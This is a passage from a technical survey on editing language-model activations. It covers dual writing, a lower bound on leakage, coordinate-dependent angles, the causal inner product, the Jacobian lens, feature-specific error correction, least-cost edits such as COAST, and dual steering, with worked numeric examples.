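When directions outnumber dimensions, G has no inverse and no set of vectors can isolate every feature exactly. Frame theory, which studies spanning sets that may contain more vectors than dimensions, offers a substitute. Let D be the matrix with the feature directions as columns. The frame operator is

S = DDᵀ = d_1d_1ᵀ + d_2d_2ᵀ + … + d_md_mᵀ,

and the canonical dual of d_i is S⁻¹d_i. If the directions are linearly independent and span the space, this is the ordinary dual direction.

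When there are too many directions to be linearly independent, the canonical duals still give coefficients that reconstruct h exactly, but they no longer isolate features. Of all the sets of coefficients that reconstruct h, this one has the smallest sum of squares, as *Frame Theory for Signal Processing in Psychoacoustics* (2016) explains. Infinitely many other sets of duals also reconstruct every activation.

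Adding formality, d_3 = (0, 1), to the running example gives the canonical duals (0.82, −0.24) for cats, (0.3, 0.4) for happiness and (−0.24, 0.68) for formality. For h = (2.6, 0.8), the corresponding coefficients are 1.94, 1.10 and −0.08. All three are nonzero, although the text has only two of the features. If the text is happy, the true cat coefficient is 2, so subtracting 1.94d_1 leaves 0.06 of the cat feature. If it is formal, the true coefficient is 2.6, and the same edit leaves 0.66. Scaled so that its dot product with d_1 is 1, the canonical dual for cats is (1, −0.29), which is the readout LEACE uses when happiness and formality vary independently and by the same amount.

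### A lower limit on total leakage

Canonical duals are also the best writing vectors by one natural measure, which we call leakage. Suppose there are m features in n dimensions, and later layers read each feature j along its unit-length decoder vector d_j. To edit feature i, we choose a writing vector w_i with d_i · w_i = 1, so that feature i's readout changes by 1. The leakage is the sum of the squared changes in all the other readouts.

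The squared changes in all m readouts, including the intended one, add up to w_iᵀSw_i. Subject to d_i · w_i = 1, this sum is smallest when w_i is a multiple of S⁻¹d_i. The minimum is 1/p_i, where p_i = d_i · S⁻¹d_i. The intended readout contributes 1 to the sum, so the leakage is at least 1/p_i − 1.

The p_i add up to the trace of S⁻¹S. This is the n-by-n identity matrix, whose trace is n, so the average p_i is n/m. The average of 1/p_i is at least 1 divided by the average of p_i, or m/n. Averaged over all features, the leakage is therefore at least

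m/n − 1.

The Welch bound sets the same limit for writing along the decoder vectors themselves, so choosing other writing vectors can't lower it. For the SAE that Miller and colleagues used, with 65,536 decoder vectors in 2,304 dimensions, the average total squared leakage is at least 27.4 times the squared intended change. Spread evenly over the other 65,535 readouts, leakage at this minimum would change each one by about 2% of the intended change. How much this matters in practice depends on how later layers respond to many tiny changes.

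Choosing different readout vectors doesn't avoid the limit. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) derives a bound of this kind by assuming only that the table of changes has 1s on its diagonal and rank at most n. Both assumptions hold for any readout vectors, as long as each edit changes its own readout by 1.

In the three-feature example, the limit is 0.5. Writing along the original directions gives leakages of 0.36 for cats, 1.00 for happiness and 0.64 for formality, an average of 0.67. The rescaled canonical duals give 0.22, 1.00 and 0.47, an average of 0.56.

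### When the correction changes nothing

If the directions are spread evenly enough, they form a tight frame, which means S is a multiple of the identity matrix. For unit vectors the multiple is m/n, so the canonical dual is (n/m)d_i, a shorter copy of d_i. Rescaling it to produce the intended change gives d_i again. For example, three vectors 120 degrees apart have a leakage of 0.5 each, and no choice of writing vectors can improve on the vectors themselves.

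*Asymptotic Frame Theory for Analog Coding* (2021) notes that a set reaches the Welch bound on average squared overlap exactly when it is tight. Training an SAE to reduce overlap therefore leaves less for a dual correction to change. The correction helps when directions cluster, because S is then large along the crowded directions and multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the part of the writing vector that would disturb many features at once.

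### Duals of the active features

The few features active in a text usually have linearly independent directions, so we can compute ordinary duals from those features alone. The cat readout is (1, −0.75) for the happy cat text and (1, 0) for a formal cat text, because d_1 and d_3 are perpendicular. These readouts give 2 and 2.6, the correct cat coefficients for the two texts.

These readings are the coefficients that best fit the activation using only the active decoder vectors, similar to the adjusted coefficients that Bal computed for SAEs. They are accurate only if the active features are chosen well.

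Another weakness of dual writing with the active features is that it protects only those features. In the happy cat text, it moves the activation to (0, 2.75) and keeps the dot product with happiness at 2.2, but raises the dot product with formality from 0.8 to 2.75. A later layer might then treat the text as formal. The lower limit on leakage still applies to the whole dictionary, so protecting the active features can shift the disturbance to inactive ones.

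How much the active-feature correction matters depends on which features occur together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) analyses a simple SAE that uses the same vectors for encoding and decoding. In this SAE, a small training step on an example with two active features tends to make their directions more perpendicular. Training should therefore bring features that often occur together closer to perpendicular, without doing so for the whole dictionary. If this holds for larger SAEs, the duals would differ most from the decoder vectors for unusual combinations of features. An SAE with separate encoder vectors can also learn to suppress cross-talk, which is part of what the duals do.

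Many concepts involve groups of features. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) points out that two groups of active dictionary vectors generally span subspaces that aren't perpendicular, even if the groups have no vectors in common. Computing duals within one group therefore doesn't protect the other, so the list of vectors used to compute them has to include both groups.

### How many features separate readouts can recover

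Garg and colleagues ask how much separate readout vectors help when there are many more features than dimensions. In their model, at most k of m features are active at once, with coefficients between −1 and 1. A linear readout must recover every coefficient to within ε.

For a fixed ε, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough. The proof uses random feature directions whose pairwise dot products are all below ε/k, and each feature's own direction also serves as its readout vector. If at most k features are active, the total error in each readout is below ε.

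Garg and colleagues also prove that any linear method needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, for any choice of readout vectors and feature directions. With too few dimensions, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. This creates so many interfering pairs that some readout picks up at least 2k other features. At least k of these shift the reading in the same direction, and activating them together causes an error above ε. The same lower bound applies to classifying yes-or-no features. Adding a constant and a nonlinear function to the readout, as an SAE encoder does, doesn't help much.

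So if the feature directions are already well spread, separate readout vectors can reduce the number of dimensions needed by little more than a factor of log k, ignoring constant factors. They help more when the directions are clustered, as in the example where all the directions point almost the same way and the readouts still work.

These guarantees cover the worst case. For 65,536 features with 20 active at once and an error of at most 0.5, the random construction needs about 71,000 dimensions, more than one per feature. Interference is usually much smaller than in the worst case because contributions with different signs partly cancel. With evenly spread directions in 2,304 dimensions, 20 active features with coefficients randomly set to 1 or −1 would typically cause an error of about 0.09 in each reading.

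## How later layers read the change

The case for dual writing assumed that later layers read each feature along its own direction. If they read along other vectors, an edit's side effects depend on q_j · w, the dot product of a later readout vector q_j with the writing vector w, and the angles between feature directions don't determine them.

### Angles depend on coordinates

We can change the angles between feature directions in a network without changing its outputs. Suppose we multiply every activation at one layer by an invertible matrix M, then adjust the next layer's weights to undo this. Each activation h becomes Mh, each writing vector w becomes Mw, and each readout vector q becomes M⁻ᵀq (the transposed inverse of M, times q). Every reading stays the same, because the dot product of M⁻ᵀq with Mw is still q · w. The dot product of two feature directions generally changes, because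 M multiplies both.

In the running example, the cat direction is d_1 = (1, 0) and the happiness direction is d_2 = (0.6, 0.8). Let M have the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), and suppose a later layer reads happiness along d_2.

| Quantity | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Cat direction | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Happiness direction | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| Cosine between the two directions | 0.6 | 0 |
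| The later layer's readout vector for happiness | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 1) |
| Change in that readout after adding the cat direction | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Perpendicular feature directions in the new coordinates don't guarantee clean edits, because adding the cat direction still raises the happiness reading by 0.6. If the later layer read along (0, 1.25) instead, the change would be zero in both coordinate systems, even though the feature directions have a cosine of 0.6 in the first. Unlike cosine, linear dependence doesn't change with the coordinates, because no invertible M can make dependent directions independent.

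In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out that a steering vector and a probe are both stored as lists of n numbers but change differently under M. They prove that no conversion from one to the other works in every coordinate system. To turn a probe into a steering vector, a researcher must first choose an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles.

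The edits compared so far differ in whether they depend on this choice. Dual reading moves the activation along a feature direction by an amount taken from a readout, so it is the same edit in any coordinates. The same goes for LEACE, whose covariance matrix changes along with the activations, and for subtracting a decoder vector, if we convert the encoder too. (Retraining the SAE could give a different dictionary, because its loss measures the length of the reconstruction error.)

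Orthogonal projection does depend on the coordinates. The text with cats and happiness has the activation (2.6, 0.8), which M turns into (2, 1). Projecting out the cat direction in the new coordinates gives (0, 1), and converting back gives (0.6, 0.8), the correct activation for a happy text without cats. The same procedure in the original coordinates gave (0, 0.8).

Transformers don't allow every M, however. Most current language models divide the activation by its length, up to a constant, before each block uses it. In the example, M shortens (2.6, 0.8) from length 2.72 to 2.24 but leaves (1, 0) at length 1. The division would therefore rescale the two activations differently, and no fixed matrix in the next layer could undo both changes. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, prove that under this kind of normalisation the only allowed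 changes are rotations and reflections, possibly with a uniform rescaling, all of which preserve angles.

Angles in the residual stream of such a model are therefore real properties of the model, but they don't determine which directions later layers read. Inside an attention head, the angles themselves are arbitrary to some extent. A head compares positions by taking dot products between query and key vectors, so a change to the keys can be undone by a matching change to the queries. Yao and colleagues note that some of this freedom remains in models that encode position by rotating queries and keys.

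### An inner product from output words

The readout vectors at the end of the network are known exactly. A language model scores each possible next word y by taking the dot product of its final activation h and that word's output vector u_y, then converts the scores into probabilities. The log odds of "queen" over "king" are therefore h · (u_queen − u_king), so the difference between the two output vectors is a readout vector for gender.

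Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, used such differences to choose an inner product. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and English-versus-French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-versus-French and English-versus-Russian are not. Let q_W be the readout vector for concept W, averaged over many word pairs. A causal inner product is one that makes the readout vectors of all causally separable concepts orthogonal, so that

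q_Wᵀ A q_Z = 0

for every separable pair W and Z, where A is the symmetric, positive definite matrix that defines the inner product.

The matrix A also converts readout vectors into writing vectors. If w = A q_W, then w has a positive dot product with q_W and a dot product of zero with q_Z for every concept Z that is separable from W. Adding w to the final activation should therefore change W without changing the separable concepts. This is a form of dual writing, but the dot products it keeps fixed are with vectors that the model uses to compute its output.

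Finding A directly would require a list of a great many concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept carries no information about the value of a separable one. Learning that the word is French, for example, shouldn't help us guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption narrows A down to a family of matrices, from which they select the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output word vectors:

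w = Cov(u)⁻¹ q_W.

If the word vectors in the running example were sums of d_1 and d_2 with uncorrelated coefficients, this formula would turn the readout d_1 into a multiple of (1, −0.75), the dual direction. LEACE has a similar formula that goes the other way, from a writing vector to a readout.

The main tests used LLaMA-2 7B and 27 concepts, most of them grammatical, such as singular to plural. For 26 of the concepts, the difference between the words in a pair lined up with the direction estimated from the other pairs far more than differences between random words did. Most concept directions were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, except those for related concepts such as verb forms. The ordinary dot product gave a similar pattern in LLaMA-2, though the direction for word frequency overlapped with those for many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, only the causal inner product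 separated the concepts.

The steering test used contexts in which LLaMA-2 predicts "king". Adding the writing vector for male-to-female raised the odds of "queen" over "king" and barely changed the odds of "King" over "king". After "Long live the", the top prediction changed from "king" to "Queen" at a strength of 0.1 and to "queen" at 0.2. "Queen" was likelier than "queen" before the edit, so the reversal at 0.2 shows that the edit shifted capitalisation slightly.

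These experiments edit only the final activation, so no later layer can transform the change. They also cover only concepts that pairs of single-token words can express, which excludes concepts such as truthfulness.

### Orthogonality that appears by default

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that almost everything looks orthogonal under this inner product. It tests a later study that applied the same method to hierarchies such as mammals within animals. Words for joy were nearly orthogonal to the direction for sadness, although we would expect opposites to have a negative dot product. The tests also found near-orthogonality for meaningless categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and for real animal categories with random, untrained word vectors.

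This is because using the inverse covariance is equivalent to whitening the word vectors, as LEACE in effect does with activations. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly orthogonal, and any invented categories would appear to have the predicted geometry. Real models have far fewer dimensions than words, but unrelated vectors in n dimensions typically have cosines of only about 1/√n. Near-zero cosines are evidence of learned structure only if they are clearly smaller than this.

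A reader commenting on the post questions whether the test bears on orthogonality. The reader asks why anyone would expect random categories to look different, since the plotted words were also used to compute the axes. This criticism also applies to the original plots, so it is a weak defence of them.

The method doesn't make everything orthogonal, since related concepts overlapped in the LLaMA-2 results. For example, English-to-French had a large inner product with French-to-German. But random word vectors could produce some of this overlap too. If the two lists used the same French words, each of those words would be added in one difference and subtracted in the other. With random vectors, this alone gives a cosine of −0.5.

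The result for held-out word pairs is good evidence that output word vectors contain consistent concept directions, because if the vectors were random, we would not expect "king" and "queen" to differ in the same direction as "actor" and "actress". The evidence that the causal inner product is the right way to measure angles between these directions is weaker. For editing, the most important question is whether w leaves other readouts unchanged, and we can check this directly by computing the dot products of w with the output word vectors.

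### Carrying output readouts back to an earlier layer

Most edits happen in earlier layers, where we need to know how the rest of the network transforms the change before the output vectors read it. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in 2026, estimates this by treating the remaining layers as linear. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the final activation with respect to the earlier one. It varies with the text, so the lens averages it over many texts and positions, adding up the effects on the current position and all later ones. If J is the average, the lens vector for word t is

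v_t = Jᵀ u_t.

The lens vector v_t is a readout vector at the earlier layer. A small edit δ changes the score of word t by about v_t · δ on average, up to the scale set by the final normalisation. Suppose that, on average, the layers in between preserve the first coordinate and halve the second. An output vector (0.6, 0.8) then becomes the lens vector (0.6, 0.4), and an edit along (0, 1) has half the effect predicted from the output vector alone.

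To steer toward word s, Murphy and Brostow add a multiple of its lens vector v_s, because this direction raises the score of s fastest per unit length. The predicted change in the score of any other word t is proportional to v_t · v_s. The Gram matrix of the lens vectors contains these dot products for every pair of words, so it can be used to predict all the side effects. For example, if the lens vectors for "dog" and "puppy" have a larger dot product than those for "dog" and "carburetor", steering toward "dog" should raise the score of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". Unlike G, this Gram matrix contains dot products between readout vectors, one of which also serves as the writing vector.

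They tested the prediction in 19 language models from five families, with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Halfway through each model, they steered toward 300 words, one at a time, and measured the changes in the log-probabilities of 1,500 candidate words. Each steering vector was as long as a typical activation. Before comparing the changes with the prediction, they subtracted each steered word's average effect and each candidate's average change, so words that rise after any large disturbance wouldn't count as successes.

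The predicted and measured side effects had an average rank correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.01–0.04 when the words were shuffled. In 18 of the 19 models, steering also made the target word the top prediction, as intended, for 92–100% of the words.

This is strong evidence that dot products between readout and writing vectors determine much of the side effects, especially since the edits were far too large to assume a linear approximation would hold. The test concerns the order of the side effects more than their size, and it covers only effects on output words, not on other features inside the model. A rank correlation of 0.70 also leaves about half of the variation in ranks unexplained.

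Side effects depended on the writing vector as well as on the target word. When each model was steered with its own lens vectors, side effects correlated at 0.44–0.51 between models from different families. The correlation was 0.62–0.68 when each model was steered with its average activation for the word instead. To predict the side effects of another writing vector w, such as an SAE's decoder vector, we would compute v_t · w.

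### Thresholds, normalisation and attention

Thresholds are one reason the linear prediction fails. Suppose a later unit reads happiness along d_2, subtracts 0.7 and sets negative results to zero. In a text with neither cats nor happiness, adding d_1 raises the reading from 0 to 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the unit's output stays at zero. In a happy text, the same edit raises the reading from 1 to 1.6 and the output from 0.3 to 0.9, so the full leak of 0.6 reaches the output.

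The derivative of the unit's output is zero for the first text, so the linear prediction is zero for an edit of any size. But adding 2d_1 would give a reading of 1.2 and an output of 0.5. A large edit can therefore activate a pathway that is inactive in the ordinary run. Averaging the derivative over texts doesn't fix this. If the unit is active in 20% of texts, the average derivative predicts a leak of 0.12 from adding d_1, while the actual leak is 0 in most texts and 0.6 in the others.

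Normalisation divides the activation by its length, so an edit that changes the length rescales every reading. Subtracting 2d_1 from (2.6, 0.8) lowers the dot product with d_2, the happiness direction, from 2.2 to 1.0, but it also shortens the activation from 2.72 to 1. The dot product divided by the length therefore rises from 0.81 to 1, and a layer that reads the normalised activation would register more happiness after the edit.

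One feature usually makes up much less of a real activation than cats do in this example, so removing it should rescale the other readings much less. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's strong steering edits, however, lengthened activations so much that normalisation would shrink readings by at least a third along any vector perpendicular to the edit.

Attention can shift abruptly in response to an edit. A head computes a score for each position, the query–key dot product, and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. With two positions whose scores differ by 4, the lower-scoring one gets 1.8% of the weight. Raising its score by 1 increases this to only 4.7%. Raising it by 4 gives 50%, where the derivative at the starting point would predict about 9%, and raising it by 8 gives 98%. Once the weights shift, the head copies information from a different token, which can concern features unrelated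 to the edit. If the researcher edits every position, both queries and keys change, and the scores contain a term that grows with the square of the steering strength.

### A test for error correction

The threshold example suggests that a network could use nonlinear steps to remove interference systematically. Theoretical work on superposition implies that a network has to do this if it computes with more features than it has dimensions, because interference would otherwise build up from layer to layer. Such a network should respond more to a push along a single feature direction than to an equally large push spread over several.

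Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. Their main experiments used the language model Gemma-2-9B and its activations at the last token of 30 short web texts. They rotated each activation at an early layer toward a chosen direction, keeping its length constant, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. Small rotations had little effect, a pattern known as an activation plateau. They recorded the angle at which this distance passed a set threshold, first for each of two directions and then for mixtures of the two.

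They summarised each pair of directions by an exponent p. Let x_1 and x_2 be the components of a push along the two directions, each divided by the push that reaches the threshold along that direction alone. The mixtures that just reach the threshold should satisfy

x_1ᵖ + x_2ᵖ = 1.

If the later layers were linear, the squared movement would be a sum of squares and p would be 2. A linear response can't favour more directions than the activation has dimensions. If p is above 2, mixtures need a larger push, so the network favours the original directions. An even mixture of two directions needs 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times the push it would need at p = 2.

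The candidate feature directions came from three methods. Contrastive directions are differences between average activations on matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The SAE directions are the decoder vectors of frequently active features. MELBO searches for directions with the largest effect on a later layer. The controls were the main axes of variation in the activations, random directions, and averages of differences between randomly paired activations.

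| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
| SAE decoder vectors | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3.3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
| Main axes of variation | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

The result for contrastive directions also held in five other models and with different layers, texts and response measures. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the contrastive directions toward random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. The random differences are the most informative control because they reflect the overall distribution of activations but no particular concept.

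The effect in the language models is clear but small. It may be larger along the network's true feature directions, since the candidate directions are only estimates of them. In a small artificial network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions but only 2.3 to 2.6 along directions whose cosine similarity to them was about 0.8.

These results are decent evidence that later layers respond to feature directions in a way that no linear readout can explain, but less direct evidence of error correction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that plateaus might reflect some general robustness, or that later layers might return slightly unusual activations to where ordinary ones lie. Preliminary searches for directions with high p also found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

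If networks do correct errors in this way, the lower limit on total leakage matters less than it appears. An edit that changes tens of thousands of readouts by 2% each might have almost no effect after the next few thresholds, while a single large leak would survive. But the experiment measured the total movement of a late activation, so we don't know which leaks the later layers suppressed. It also excluded pairs of contrastive directions with a cosine of 0.1 or more, the pairs most likely to cause large leaks.

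### Overlap that helps

Error correction is useful if overlap is noise, but some overlap may carry information. Suppose features A and B always occur together and the network has one dimension for both. It can represent each with a vector of length 0.71, both pointing the same way, and read A by taking the dot product of the activation with A's vector. The reading is then half of A's coefficient plus half of B's. When both coefficients are 1, the reading is 1, which matches A's coefficient, and half of it comes from B. Subtracting B's contribution from the activation would lower the reading to 0.5.

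*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* finds this kind of overlap in small autoencoders trained on real text. Each input records which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia. The network compresses this record into far fewer dimensions. It then reconstructs the record by reading each word along its own direction, adding a constant and setting negative results to zero. Words that often occur together get overlapping directions. For example, "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", but the contributions of all twelve months together nearly cancel.

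The reading of a word can depend heavily on contributions from other words, as it did for "Beatles". The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. In real passages, the network accounted for more than half of the variance in whether the word was present, and other words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it. When similar words occurred without "Beatles", a negative constant and the cut-off at zero suppressed the false reading. The same feature can therefore benefit from both helpful overlap and error correction.

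This kind of overlap also allows smaller weights. If a network gives each word a direction of length about 1 and filters out the interference, the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of words, compared with only roughly the number of dimensions if it relies on correlations. In the experiments, related words clustered more when compression was strong or when training penalised large weights, as language model training usually does.

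These autoencoders have a single hidden layer and use the same vectors for writing and reading, so we can't tell from them how common helpful overlap is in language models. If it is common, reducing spill isn't always an improvement. For example, removing "December" from an activation lowers the reading for "Christmas", and that reading should fall if the network uses "December" as evidence for "Christmas". Dual writing could hold the reading constant, but the activation would then contain strong evidence for Christmas with no source for it in the text.

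One way to tell the two cases apart is to delete "December" from the input text and run the network again. If the "Christmas" reading falls about as much as it did after the activation edit, the edit has reproduced an inference the network normally makes. If the reading hardly changes, the fall after the edit was probably an artefact.

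## Edits that minimise a stated off-target cost

Dual writing keeps a chosen list of readings fixed and lets everything else change. When a network has more features than dimensions, no edit can keep every reading fixed. A researcher can instead assign a penalty to each unwanted change and choose the edit with the lowest total penalty. The result depends on the penalties, which recent methods set very differently.

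### The least-cost edit

Suppose the aim is to raise a reading r · h by c. Write v for the edit, so that r · v = c. Let q_1, q_2 and so on be the other readout vectors, and let a_j be the price of a squared change in reading j. The total cost is then

a_1(q_1 · v)² + a_2(q_2 · v)² + … = vᵀCv, with C = a_1q_1q_1ᵀ + a_2q_2q_2ᵀ + ….

The researcher can also choose the cost matrix C directly, without listing any readouts. We assume that C is invertible, so every nonzero edit has a positive cost.

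At the minimum, the gradient of the cost must be parallel to r. Otherwise, a small step at right angles to r would lower the cost without affecting r · v. The gradient is 2Cv, so v must be a multiple of C⁻¹r, and the condition r · v = c fixes the multiple:

v = c C⁻¹r / (rᵀC⁻¹r).

The edit v has cost c²/(rᵀC⁻¹r). Any other edit with the same effect on r · h has the form v + g, where r · g = 0. Because Cv is parallel to r, the cross term gᵀCv is zero, so the other edit's cost is higher by gᵀCg.

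For example, let C = diag(4, 1), so that a move along the first coordinate has four times the off-target cost of an equal move along the second. Let r = (1, 1) and c = 1. Then C⁻¹r = (0.25, 1) and rᵀC⁻¹r = 1.25, which gives v = (0.2, 0.8) with a cost of 0.8. The plain edit along r is (0.5, 0.5), with a cost of 1.25. The least-cost edit is longer than the plain edit because it makes most of the change along the second coordinate, where the cost is lower.

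Several earlier edits are special cases:

- If C is the identity matrix, the cost is the squared length of the edit, and the formula gives plain steering along r.
- If C is the frame operator S, the sum of d_jd_jᵀ over all feature directions, and r is d_i, the formula gives a multiple of the canonical dual of d_i.
- If C is the covariance of the output word vectors, it gives the writing vector from the causal inner product.

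LEACE solves the same problem but swaps the roles of r and v and uses the activation covariance as the cost. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) penalises directions along which other named classes vary and uses the remaining directions to filter a difference of means.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *FishBack* that any direction that changes the target reading is optimal for some choice of the cost matrix C. An argument for an edit therefore has to justify the choice of C, as well as show that the edit is optimal under it.

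If the highest off-target cost among directions is κ times the lowest, plain steering along r has at most (κ + 1)²/(4κ) times the minimum cost. For κ = 4 this bound is 1.5625, which equals the ratio of 1.25 to 0.8 in the example. If r were (1, 0), the plain edit would already have the minimum cost. Correcting for cost helps only if directions differ in cost and r combines low-cost directions with high-cost ones.

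### COAST

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, take the cost matrix from ordinary activations. Their method, COAST, sets the cosine between the activation and a steering direction d to a target α, and keeps the activation's length fixed. With h and d scaled to length 1, the edited activation x minimises

(x − h)ᵀC(x − h), subject to |x| = 1 and d · x = α.

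Ideally, C would be the average of ffᵀ over the directions f of all features except the target. Nobody has a complete list of those features, so COAST uses the second moment of activations, the average of hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens of web text. The cost of an edit is its average squared dot product with those activations. If activations are sums of feature directions, this matrix is the sum of d_id_jᵀ over all pairs of features, each weighted by the average of z_iz_j. A feature that is often or strongly present raises the cost of edits along its direction.

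Nguyen and colleagues also considered building C from an SAE's decoder vectors, weighted by their average squared coefficients. This would require a good SAE for every layer and would leave out the terms for features that occur together.

Because the length is fixed, the least-cost formula doesn't apply directly. In three dimensions, the allowed activations form a circle around d, like a line of latitude around a pole. COAST first rotates h directly toward d until it reaches this circle, then moves along the circle to lower the cost. Suppose d = (0, 0, 1), h = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and α = 0.6, with cost weights of 4, 1 and 1 on the three coordinates. The direct rotation gives (0.64, 0.48, 0.6) at a cost of 0.477. The lowest-cost point on the circle is about (0.70, 0.38, 0.6), at a cost of 0.445, and it preserves more of the heavily weighted first coordinate. If all directions have the same weight,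 the direct rotation is optimal.

An exact solution requires only finding the root of an equation in one unknown, but the experiments used a single gradient descent step to save time. Nguyen and colleagues scaled C so that its largest eigenvalue was 1 and set the step size to 0.3. If the constraints are ignored, this step undoes 60% of the change along the direction with the largest eigenvalue, but only 0.6% along a direction whose eigenvalue is a hundredth as large. In practice, COAST is therefore close to a direct rotation with a correction for a few dominant directions.

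### Collateral damage and benchmark accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues call the quantity (x − h)ᵀC(x − h) collateral damage. To test whether it predicts harm, they steered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with COAST and with plain addition at a range of strengths. They averaged the damage over layers and activations and compared it with accuracy on small versions of six standard benchmarks, on subjects including science, common sense and grade-school mathematics. The correlation between damage and accuracy was below −0.9 on every benchmark.

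This correlation is weak evidence for the choice of C. Stronger steering raises the damage under any cost matrix, including the identity, and strong steering also lowers accuracy. The squared length of the edit might therefore have predicted accuracy equally well, but the published analysis doesn't include that comparison.

COAST and plain addition differed in more than their use of C. In these experiments, COAST multiplied its target cosine by the absolute value of each activation's existing cosine with d. It could weaken or reverse an activation's alignment with d but never strengthen it, and it barely changed activations nearly perpendicular to d, whereas plain addition had neither limit.

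Comparing COAST with direct rotation isolates the effect of the cost matrix C, since both methods used the same targets and fixed the length. Averaged over steering strengths and benchmarks, COAST's accuracy was 0.33 and 0.29 points higher than direct rotation's on two models and 0.25 and 0.02 points lower on two others. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the step size explains the cases where COAST did worse. Since the cost matrix made almost no difference to accuracy, most of COAST's accuracy advantage over plain addition probably came from fixing the length and scaling the targets.

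### Whether frequent directions matter

COAST's cost matrix heavily penalises moving along directions in which activations are usually large. This is sensible if later layers are also most sensitive to those directions, which needs to be tested separately.

Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, tested this in the final layer of GPT-2 small, where two directions carry 90% of the variance. He pushed activations by 5% of their typical length and measured the change in predicted word probabilities by KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ (in units called nats). Pushes along the eight highest-variance directions changed the output by 0.12 nats on average, compared with 0.56 for random directions and 6.0 for the eight directions to which the output was most sensitive. In this layer, a cost based on variance would therefore give the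 most protection to directions that affect the output less than random ones do.

GPT-2 may be an extreme case. In the final layers of Pythia and Qwen models, Quemy found that keeping only the 32 directions of highest variance preserved predictions about as well as keeping the 32 that most affect the output scores. But this test removes the rest of the activation, so a direction can matter because the model is sensitive to it or because activations vary a lot along it. The effect of an edit of a given length depends only on the model's sensitivity.

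*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) separates the two factors and reports that GPT-2's sensitivity, averaged over tokens, was roughly the same along all the principal directions of its activations. If that were generally true, the right cost would be close to the plain squared length. This result is hard to reconcile with the large differences in Quemy's test, although the two tests used different layers and measures of change.

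One can also argue for the opposite cost, which penalises movement along high-variance directions less, because ordinary texts already move activations a long way along them. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses this reasoning to set only the steering strength. It measures distance with the inverse of the covariance matrix, so movement along high-variance directions counts for less, and it steers as far as it can while the activation stays close to those of the target class. We can also use this distance as the cost in the least-cost formula. If the variances in the two-coordinate example are 4 and 1, using them as costs gives (0.2, 0.8), while using their inverses gives (0.8, 0.2). Which edit is better depends on whether the aim is to protect common features or to keep activations looking ordinary.

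### Dual steering

We can avoid this dispute by making the cost the change in the model's output. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, do this at the last layer, in a method they call dual steering. The softmax function turns the word scores h · u_y into probabilities P(y) proportional to exp(h · u_y), where h is the final activation and u_y is the output vector of word y. The expected output vector is the average of the output vectors, weighted by these probabilities:

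φ(h) = sum over all words y of P(y) u_y.

Plain steering adds a multiple of a probe vector r to the activation. Dual steering adds it to the expected output vector instead. It looks for a new activation h' with

φ(h') = φ(h) + t r.

The motivation is that a probe is a readout vector, like the output vectors that φ averages.

For example, suppose a vocabulary has three words, "father", "mother" and "friend", with output vectors (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The log odds of "mother" over "father" are h · (2, 0), so r = (2, 0) is a perfect probe for gender. The first coordinate of φ(h) is P(mother) − P(father), and the second is P(mother) + P(father). Adding a multiple of r to φ changes only the first coordinate, so the total probability of the two gendered words stays the same, as does that of "friend".

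| | Activation | "father" | "mother" | "friend" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (−2, 0) | 86.7% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Plain steering, halfway | (0, 0) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Dual steering, halfway | (0, 1.325) | 44.1% | 44.1% | 11.7% |
| Both methods, end | (2, 0) | 1.6% | 86.7% | 11.7% |

Plain steering moves the activation in a straight line and nearly triples the probability of "friend" along the way, while dual steering follows a curve. In this symmetric example both methods end at the same activation, so this increase appears only at intermediate strengths.

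### The local step and the theorem

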